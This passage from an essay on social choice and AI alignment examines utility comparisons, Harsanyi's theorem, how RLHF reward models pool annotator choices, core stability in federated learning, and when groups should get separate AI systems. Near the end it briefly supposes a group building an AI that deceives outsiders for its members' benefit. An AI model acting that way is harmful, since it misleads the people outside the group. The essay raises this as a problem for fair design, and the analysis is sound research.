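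Fallbacks can also be based on ownership, law, an earlier promise or an equal division of the resource, none of which refers to anybody's utility. Sen points out that people differ in what they can do with the same resources, so equal division, which looks the most neutral, can still give them unequal results. Suppose person 2 is blind, and the AI must spend a fifth of its total effort describing images to them before it can start on the work that both people want. If each person has a right to half of the effort, the even split is the only outcome in the core. Person 1 then gets 0.5 in useful work and person 2 gets only 0.3. Each would get 0.4 if person 1's share of the effort were 0.4 and person 2's were 0.6.

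To choose between these two divisions, we have to decide whether person 2's extra need should count. That decision compares the two people's opportunities, but it doesn't require knowing how much satisfaction either person gets. Someone who rejects comparisons of utility can therefore still compare resources, as John Rawls did in his theory of justice, or capabilities, as Sen does. Refusing all comparisons isn't neutral, because it leaves the existing fallbacks in place, including those of the landless farmers.

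### Trade-offs in a decision-maker's own choices

Another objection to refusing comparisons is that anyone who has to choose between helping different people makes a trade-off anyway. Suppose an AI has one spare hour, which it can give to person 1 or person 2 but cannot divide, and both want it. If the AI refuses to trade one person's interests off against the other's, it has no reason to pick either person, and the hour may go to waste. The core permits this waste because the pair could block it only with an option that makes both people better off, and there is none. The stricter core, in which a group can block if some members gain and none lose, excludes the waste but doesn't determine who should get the hour.

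Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave this objection a mathematical basis. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick had all wanted to maximise the sum of well-being, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, write that the case for adding it up lacked a clear foundation until Harsanyi. His aggregation theorem, in a common version, makes these assumptions:

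- Each person's preferences over lotteries fit expected utility theory.
- The decision-maker's preferences over lotteries do too.
- If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the decision-maker. If somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the decision-maker prefers it too.

The decision-maker's utility W must then be a weighted sum of everybody's utilities,

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + b,

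where every weight wᵢ can be positive and b is a constant. The argument is as follows:

1. Write down everyone's expected utilities under each lottery. If two lotteries give the same list, everybody is indifferent between them, so the decision-maker is too. W therefore depends only on the list.
2. A coin flip between two lotteries gives a list halfway between their lists. The decision-maker's utility must also be halfway between the two values of W, and the same is true for any other probability. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property.
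3. If one person gains and nobody loses, W must rise, so the weights must be positive. (If some people's utilities always move together, several sets of weights may fit, and at least one of them is positive.)

We can infer the weights from a decision-maker's choices. Suppose getting the hour is worth 1 to each person on their own scale, and not getting it is worth 0. If the decision-maker is indifferent between giving person 1 the hour for certain and giving person 2 a 50% chance of it, with the hour otherwise wasted, then w₁ = ½w₂, so the decision-maker counts the hour as twice as valuable when person 2 gets it.

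The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. If we multiply person 2's utilities by ten, their weight falls to a tenth and every choice stays the same. The weights describe the decision-maker's trade-offs, and another decision-maker could satisfy all the assumptions with very different weights. The utilities in the formula also represent preferences over lotteries, and we need a further assumption to treat them as measures of well-being. A decision-maker who meets the theorem's conditions must act as if some rate of exchange between people's utilities were correct, but this does not refute Robbins's view that we cannot know whose satisfaction is greater.

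One can reject the conditions. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a decision-maker should care about giving people a fair chance. If the weights make the decision-maker indifferent between giving the hour to person 1 and to person 2, expected utility theory requires the decision-maker to find a coin flip between them equally good. Many people think the coin flip is better because it gives both a chance. That preference is reasonable, but it still treats the two people's claims as equal.

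Defenders of the core can also point out that people who negotiate for themselves don't need a single decision-maker with fixed weights. This explains why fallbacks matter so differently in the two approaches. When person 1's older system improved from 0.4 to 0.6 in the first example, the possible splits of the shared AI stayed the same, so a decision-maker whose weights select a single split would select the same one before and after. But if that split gave person 1 half of the effort, it was in the core before the improvement, and person 1 would block it afterwards.

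## Should an AI that serves many people aim for the core?

Developers of language models already combine the preferences of many people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose between two answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Each person only says which of two answers they prefer, but the usual way of pooling these choices involves comparing people's utilities.

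### Noise as a unit of utility

People who see the same pair of answers twice don't always make the same choice. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices are more consistent when the difference in utility is larger. In the version that Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, person i picks a over b with probability

F((uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b))/τ), where F(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

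τ is the amount of noise in the choices, and Dong and colleagues set it to 1 for everybody. We can infer from choices only the utility difference divided by the noise, so a person with a strong preference who chooses carelessly can look the same as a person with a weak preference who chooses carefully. Giving everybody the same τ measures each person's utility in units of their own noise and treats those units as equal.

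Suppose two users compare answers a and b many times, and the reward model gives the higher score to the answer they chose in more than half of their pooled comparisons.

| | User 1 picks a | User 2 picks a | Pooled rate for a | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original choices | 90% | 20% | 55% | a |
| User 2 has half the noise | 90% | 6% | 48% | b |

User 2 prefers b in both rows. At first the strength of this preference equals ln 4, or about 1.39 units of noise. Halving user 2's noise doubles it to 2.77 units, which lowers the chance of picking a to 1 in 17. User 2 may only have started reading the answers more carefully, but this is enough to change the result. The result would also change if we averaged the two users' utilities in noise units, because user 1's preference for a equals 2.20 units, which is more than 1.39 but less than 2.77.

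If we record only which answer each user picks more often, user 1 prefers a and user 2 prefers b in both rows. If changing the answer requires both users to agree, both answers are in the core before and after. So the noise doesn't change the core, but the core doesn't determine which answer to give.

With more than two answers, the score also depends on which answers people see. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that an idealised reward model ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative. Suppose three people prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, so a wins. Now add b′, a slightly worse copy of b that everybody ranks just below it. If a first place is worth two points and a second place one, a gets 6 and b gets 7, so b wins. Under majority rule, a is the only answer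 in the core with or without b′.

Numerical ratings have a similar problem with units. *PEBS* (2026) points out that some annotators stretch a 0–100 scale while others compress it, and that pooled training mixes these habits with real differences in quality. Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't remove the comparison between people. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that when a language model repeatedly scores the same plan for several people, it can implicitly give them different weights each time.

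### Estimating average utility

One response is to accept the noise unit and estimate average utility properly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that the usual reward model fails to do this. Suppose 70% of users prefer a new answer to the old one by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer the old one by 10 units. The new answer is worse on average by 2.3 units. But the first group picks it 73% of the time and the second almost never, so it gets 51% of the choices and the reward model scores it higher. This would still happen if the second group's preference were a million units strong, because their chance of picking the new answer is already close to zero and can't fall below it.

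When the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the usual fit gives more weight to the utilities of users whose choices are more uncertain, so a strong preference counts for less than its full size.

The *sign estimator* trains the reward model only to rank the more popular answer in each pair first, whereas the usual training fits the model to the rate at which people pick each answer. If users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the more popular answer also has the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated users modelled on real people, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons the model got wrong fell from 12% to 8%.

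This is an improvement if average utility in noise units is the right target. But the method assumes that everybody has the same noise. In the two-user example it would switch from a to b, just as the usual method does, and it would still choose the new answer in the 70–30 example, where the utilities are not symmetric.

No method can recover average utility from pooled choices without an assumption of this kind. Halpern and colleagues explain that populations with different average utilities can produce the same choice rates. A 51% rate for the new answer could also come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers it.

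*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats in pooled comparisons. Among methods that see one anonymous comparison per person, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility when choices are nearly noiseless. The guarantee assumes that everybody's utilities lie between 0 and 1. This assumption limits how much one person's preference can outweigh another's, so it is also an interpersonal comparison.

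Asking each person more questions helps in some ways. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, and that response times can carry information about preference strength. But even with more choices from user 2, we could not tell whether they choose consistently because they care more or because they read more carefully.

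Someone also has to decide how to combine the estimates. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues for a sum with equal weights and says that unequal weights would need a strong justification. But equal weights have no meaning until someone has chosen the units for each person's utility. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) adjusts rewards using the past statistics of each user's preference group. This is close to the variance normalisation discussed earlier, and it compares people's utilities in a similar way.

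### Whether annotations record preferences

The core avoids the noise unit, but it still needs people to have preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotations do not record preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and give a different answer months later. Others form a preference on the spot, so the wording or order of the options can change it. Annotators may also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

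Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human feedback. This changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out in a large group, so a shift of this size suggests that inconsistent annotators lean in a particular direction.

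This evidence counts against treating noise as a unit of utility, because inconsistent answers can come from a weak preference, a misunderstood question or no opinion. It is also a problem for the core, because if someone's ranking changes from one week to the next, the groups that would block an outcome can change too. Ordinal methods need less information from each answer, but the answers still have to reflect a ranking.

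### Exaggeration and other misreports

The first argument for a core-based target is that nobody has to estimate a common unit of utility or defend it to the people it disadvantages. This holds for the core over sure outcomes, but the argument is weaker for the proportional-share core that Blair and Larson applied to text, which needs no common unit but does need cardinal utilities and a zero point for each person.

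A second argument for the core is that people can't gain by exaggerating how much they care. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show how averaging ratings from 0 to 10 can reward exaggeration. In their example, one person thinks an answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, but a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to the 3 this person wants. Pooling people's choices can reward exaggeration too. User 2 can make b win by picking it every time, even when unsure.

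People who report only a ranking can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer one option to another, but they can still misreport the ranking. When the two people's older systems were worth 40% and 30% of the shared AI's effort, the core gave person 1 between 40% and 70%. If person 1 claims to like their older system as much as 60%, the core shrinks to between 60% and 70%. If person 2 also claims 60%, the core is empty, and both may end up with their older systems even though they could have had something better.

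Conitzer and colleagues cite the general theorem that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. Their example also shows that cardinal reports can be safe from manipulation in special cases. If the system uses the median rating instead of the average, the result stays at 6 whether the first person reports 3 or 0. The core removes one kind of manipulation, but other methods can do that too, and people can still misreport their fallbacks.

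### Core stability in federated learning

The third argument is that a core outcome gives every group a reason to stay. In *federated learning*, several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without sharing their raw data. This is a good test of the argument because any of them can stop contributing.

Ray Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the proportional-share core to this setting in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*. A participant's utility is a constant M minus the model's average error, or *loss*, on that participant's data. As before, a group S of the n participants counts only |S|/n of the utility each member would get from another model.

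The motivation is that one participant with bad data can spoil a shared model. Here is a version of their example with numbers:

| | Loss of participant 1 | Loss of participant 2 | Loss of participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1000 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 900 |

Participant 3's data are so noisy that no model predicts them well. Model B has the lower average loss, so the standard method, which minimises that average, selects it. This makes the losses of participants 1 and 2 ten times as large, while participant 3's falls by only a tenth. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues say that their approach never compares the losses of two participants, and that participants 1 and 2 would block model B.

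Whether the pair blocks depends on M, which can be any number greater than a participant's largest possible loss. With M = 11 for participants 1 and 2, model A gives each a utility of 10 and model B gives each 1. They block model B because two thirds of 10 is more than 1. With M = 1001, the utilities are 1000 and 991, and they don't block because two thirds of 1000 is less than 991. The result changes at M = 28. So the choice of zero point, discussed earlier, can decide whether the protection works.

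The training method CoreFed maximises the product of the participants' utilities. In each round it divides a participant's contribution to the update by that participant's current utility, so people the model serves badly have more influence. This finds a model in the core when utilities are concave, as they are in linear and logistic regression. For neural networks, the guarantee is approximate and covers only alternatives close to the current model.

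The experiments used one value of M per dataset. In one image-recognition test with three participants, standard training gave them utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46, and CoreFed gave them 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32. The first participant alone would have blocked the standard model, since a third of 1.63 is more than 0.25. Another test added noise to two participants' data. CoreFed raised the utility of the participant with the noisiest data from 1.42 to 1.95 and slightly lowered the utilities of the other two. This may be fair, but it is the reverse of the motivating example, in which the participants with clean data needed protection.

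The definition also does not ensure that participants have a reason to stay. With M = 1001, model B passes the test, but if participants 1 and 2 can train model A by themselves, each can cut their loss from 10 to 1 by leaving. The rule counts only two thirds of a departing pair's utility, but a pair that actually left would keep all of it. To find out whether a group would leave, one could train a model on its data and let each member compare their loss under that model with their loss under the shared one. This requires neither M nor comparisons between participants, though testing every group would take a lot of computation.

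In *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) write that the earlier guarantees rest on assumptions too strong to be practical. They instead use ordinal information, judging each model by its place in a participant's ranking, and prove that stable models exist in very general settings.

The *proportional veto core* lets each group rule out a share of the options in proportion to its size. A group S blocks an option if all its members prefer more than a fraction 1 − |S|/n of the options to it. With three participants and ten models, one participant can rule out their worst three, and two participants can rule out any model to which both prefer the same four others. Applying a strictly increasing function to anyone's utilities doesn't change which models are blocked. But adding ten useless models to the list does, because a participant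 can then rule out their worst six of twenty, and all six may be models nobody would have chosen. Someone therefore has to decide which models count and, if there are infinitely many, how to measure a share of them.

Other researchers use payments to keep participants from leaving. In *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the payoff to minimize the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied group. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) lets participants form groups that each train their own model and share the surplus. Payments make sense between companies, but they bring back transferable utility, with money as the common unit.

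### Who chooses within the core

The main argument against aiming for the core is that it often leaves the most important decision to whoever picks an outcome within it. If the core allows person 1 to get anything from 40% to 70% of an AI's effort, a provider that wants to please person 1 can pick 70% and truthfully say that no group could do better by leaving. The selection rules described earlier would narrow the choice, but the provider would also choose which rule to use.

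The core is therefore more useful as a test than as a target. A developer could choose an outcome by some other method and then check whether any group has a reason to reject it. Even the weakest version, which only checks whether everybody prefers something else, can find real faults. Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model that scores answers with a limited set of features can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers. The model has to fit all comparisons with the same few parameters, so it may get a unanimous one wrong in order to fit others better.

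To run stronger tests, a developer needs to know who prefers what. The developer can't tell from a pooled rate of 60% whether the members of a particular group agree. *PEBS* notes that the usual training objective discards the annotator's identity.

### Ranking AI policies

People would also have to rank whole policies, and a policy determines how the AI responds to every possible prompt. With just 20 prompts and two possible answers to each, there are more than a million policies.

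Asking about one prompt at a time makes the task manageable but can miss what people care about. Someone may want an AI to criticise both candidates in an election or neither, so whether they want it to criticise the first depends on whether it criticises the second. Annotators also see only a small sample of prompts and answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that a preference model must then generalise to new prompts, answers and people.

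A developer could instead predict each person's ranking. Conitzer and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how a given person would rate an answer, then applying a voting rule to the predictions. The predictions could also show which groups would block a policy, but one wrong prediction about a single member can make a group appear to block an outcome it would accept, or accept one it would block.

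People may not have some preferences until somebody asks about them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that they may be unable to compare some options at all. The core can handle incomplete rankings, but a person who can't compare two policies will not join a group that wants to switch from one to the other. Missing comparisons therefore make the core larger and make whatever policy is already in place harder to replace.

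### Choosing a fallback for a shared AI

A developer who wants to calculate the core also needs a fallback for each group, which is often unclear when one AI serves everybody. There are at least four candidates:

- *No AI*: anyone who rejects the shared policy leaves everybody without the AI.
- *Separate AIs*: each group can build or buy its own system.
- *A random person's favourite*: without an agreement, the AI adopts the preferred policy of a randomly chosen person.
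- *Equal shares*: each person controls the same share of a resource such as computing power, and groups can pool their shares.

Suppose three colleagues share an assistant that can write brief, medium or detailed answers. Persons 1 and 2 like brief answers best and detailed ones least, and person 3 has the opposite ranking. Each person rates medium answers 0.6 on a scale from 0 for their least favourite style to 1 for their favourite. The assistant can also pick a style by lottery. All three must agree to any shared policy.

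| Fallback | Assumption | Core | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Everybody prefers any style to no AI | All three styles | Rankings |
| Separate AIs | Everybody ranks a smaller AI with their favourite style between medium and their worst style | Medium | Rankings |
| A random person's favourite | Brief with probability ⅔, detailed with probability ⅓ | Medium with a probability from 56% to 83%, otherwise brief | Preferences over lotteries |
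| Equal shares | Persons 1 and 2 prefer the AI they can build together to medium, and person 3 ranks their own between medium and brief | Two separate AIs | Rankings of what each share can provide |

(Except in the third row, the table leaves lotteries out, since rankings alone don't tell us what people think of them.)

*No AI* requires the least information but rules out very little. It gives everyone a veto, and the person who needs the AI least can most credibly threaten to use it. It is also unrealistic when the others could carry on without the person who objects.

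*Separate AIs* is the most natural choice when groups have alternatives. Here it selects the compromise, because each side would rather have medium answers than a weaker system of its own. The result depends on how good those systems are and who can afford them. A large company may be able to build a competitive model while a small charity can't, so this fallback gives richer groups more bargaining power.

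*A random person's favourite* treats people equally and works even when nobody can leave, as with a single public statement. But people have to compare a sure policy with a lottery, so rankings are not enough. Persons 1 and 2 value the lottery at 0.67 and medium answers at 0.6, so they reject medium answers. If they valued medium answers at 0.7, they would accept them, although their ranking of the three styles would be the same.

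*Equal shares* needs only people's rankings once somebody has chosen the resource and divided it. It favours large groups with similar tastes. For example, persons 1 and 2 can pool their two thirds of the computing power and leave, which makes person 3 worse off than if all three had shared the medium answers. Equal shares is also of little use when there is nothing to divide, and, as Sen argued about resources, it can serve people with different needs unequally.

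None of these fallbacks requires the developer to compare utilities, but they lead to four different cores.

### When to build several AI systems

With equal shares, the core calls for two systems instead of one. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and can split up instead of making a minority eat somewhere they really dislike. Similarly, people who think an AI serves them badly may pool their resources and build their own. Berker and colleagues describe this as using core-like deviations to decide when different groups should have different systems. If a group could build a system that all its members prefer, keeping everybody on one system needs some other justification.

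*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) describes a small simulation that illustrates what groups might gain from separate models. It used 60 artificial raters in three equal groups, who liked concise, detailed or technical answers. A reward model trained on all the raters' choices pooled together predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, which is worse than guessing. Separate models for automatically detected clusters of preferences raised this to 67.9%, and accuracy improved for all three groups, so in this simulation every group had a reason to leave the pooled model. But the groups were artificial and had clearly conflicting tastes, and the study trained only reward models, so the result is only weak evidence of how often real users would gain.

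People may not need to leave to get different policies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that a service can give different users different lotteries over answers if it remembers their settings and past conversations. It also notes that a welfare guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to each subgroup. Training a separate policy for each group is easy if the groups don't overlap. If they do, K groups can produce as many as 2ᴷ combinations of memberships, which is more than a thousand for ten groups, and there can be too little data for each combination.

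Personalisation suits the three colleagues, since person 3 can have detailed answers without affecting anybody else. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. These effects would not exclude personalisation from the core if the users themselves prefer it.

Conitzer and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Separate systems may divide people unnecessarily. Some decisions cannot be split, such as a national government's choice of a system that affects all its citizens. Separate AIs may also have to deal with one another, and those with different goals could come into conflict.

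Conflict is a particular problem for the core because what a group can get on its own can depend on what outsiders do. Suppose two companies each prefer their own negotiating AI to a shared one, as long as the other keeps the shared one. If both switch to their own AIs, the AIs may fight over every contract, and both companies may be worse off.

A group's AI may also harm people outside the group. If a group can build an AI that deceives others for its members' benefit, and nobody can stop the group, then that AI is part of the group's fallback, and the core protects the group's ability to use it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour many AI systems too, but they want each to follow norms that the people affected have agreed on, including limits on harm. Such limits would have to be set before the core is calculated, because they determine which systems a group may threaten to build.
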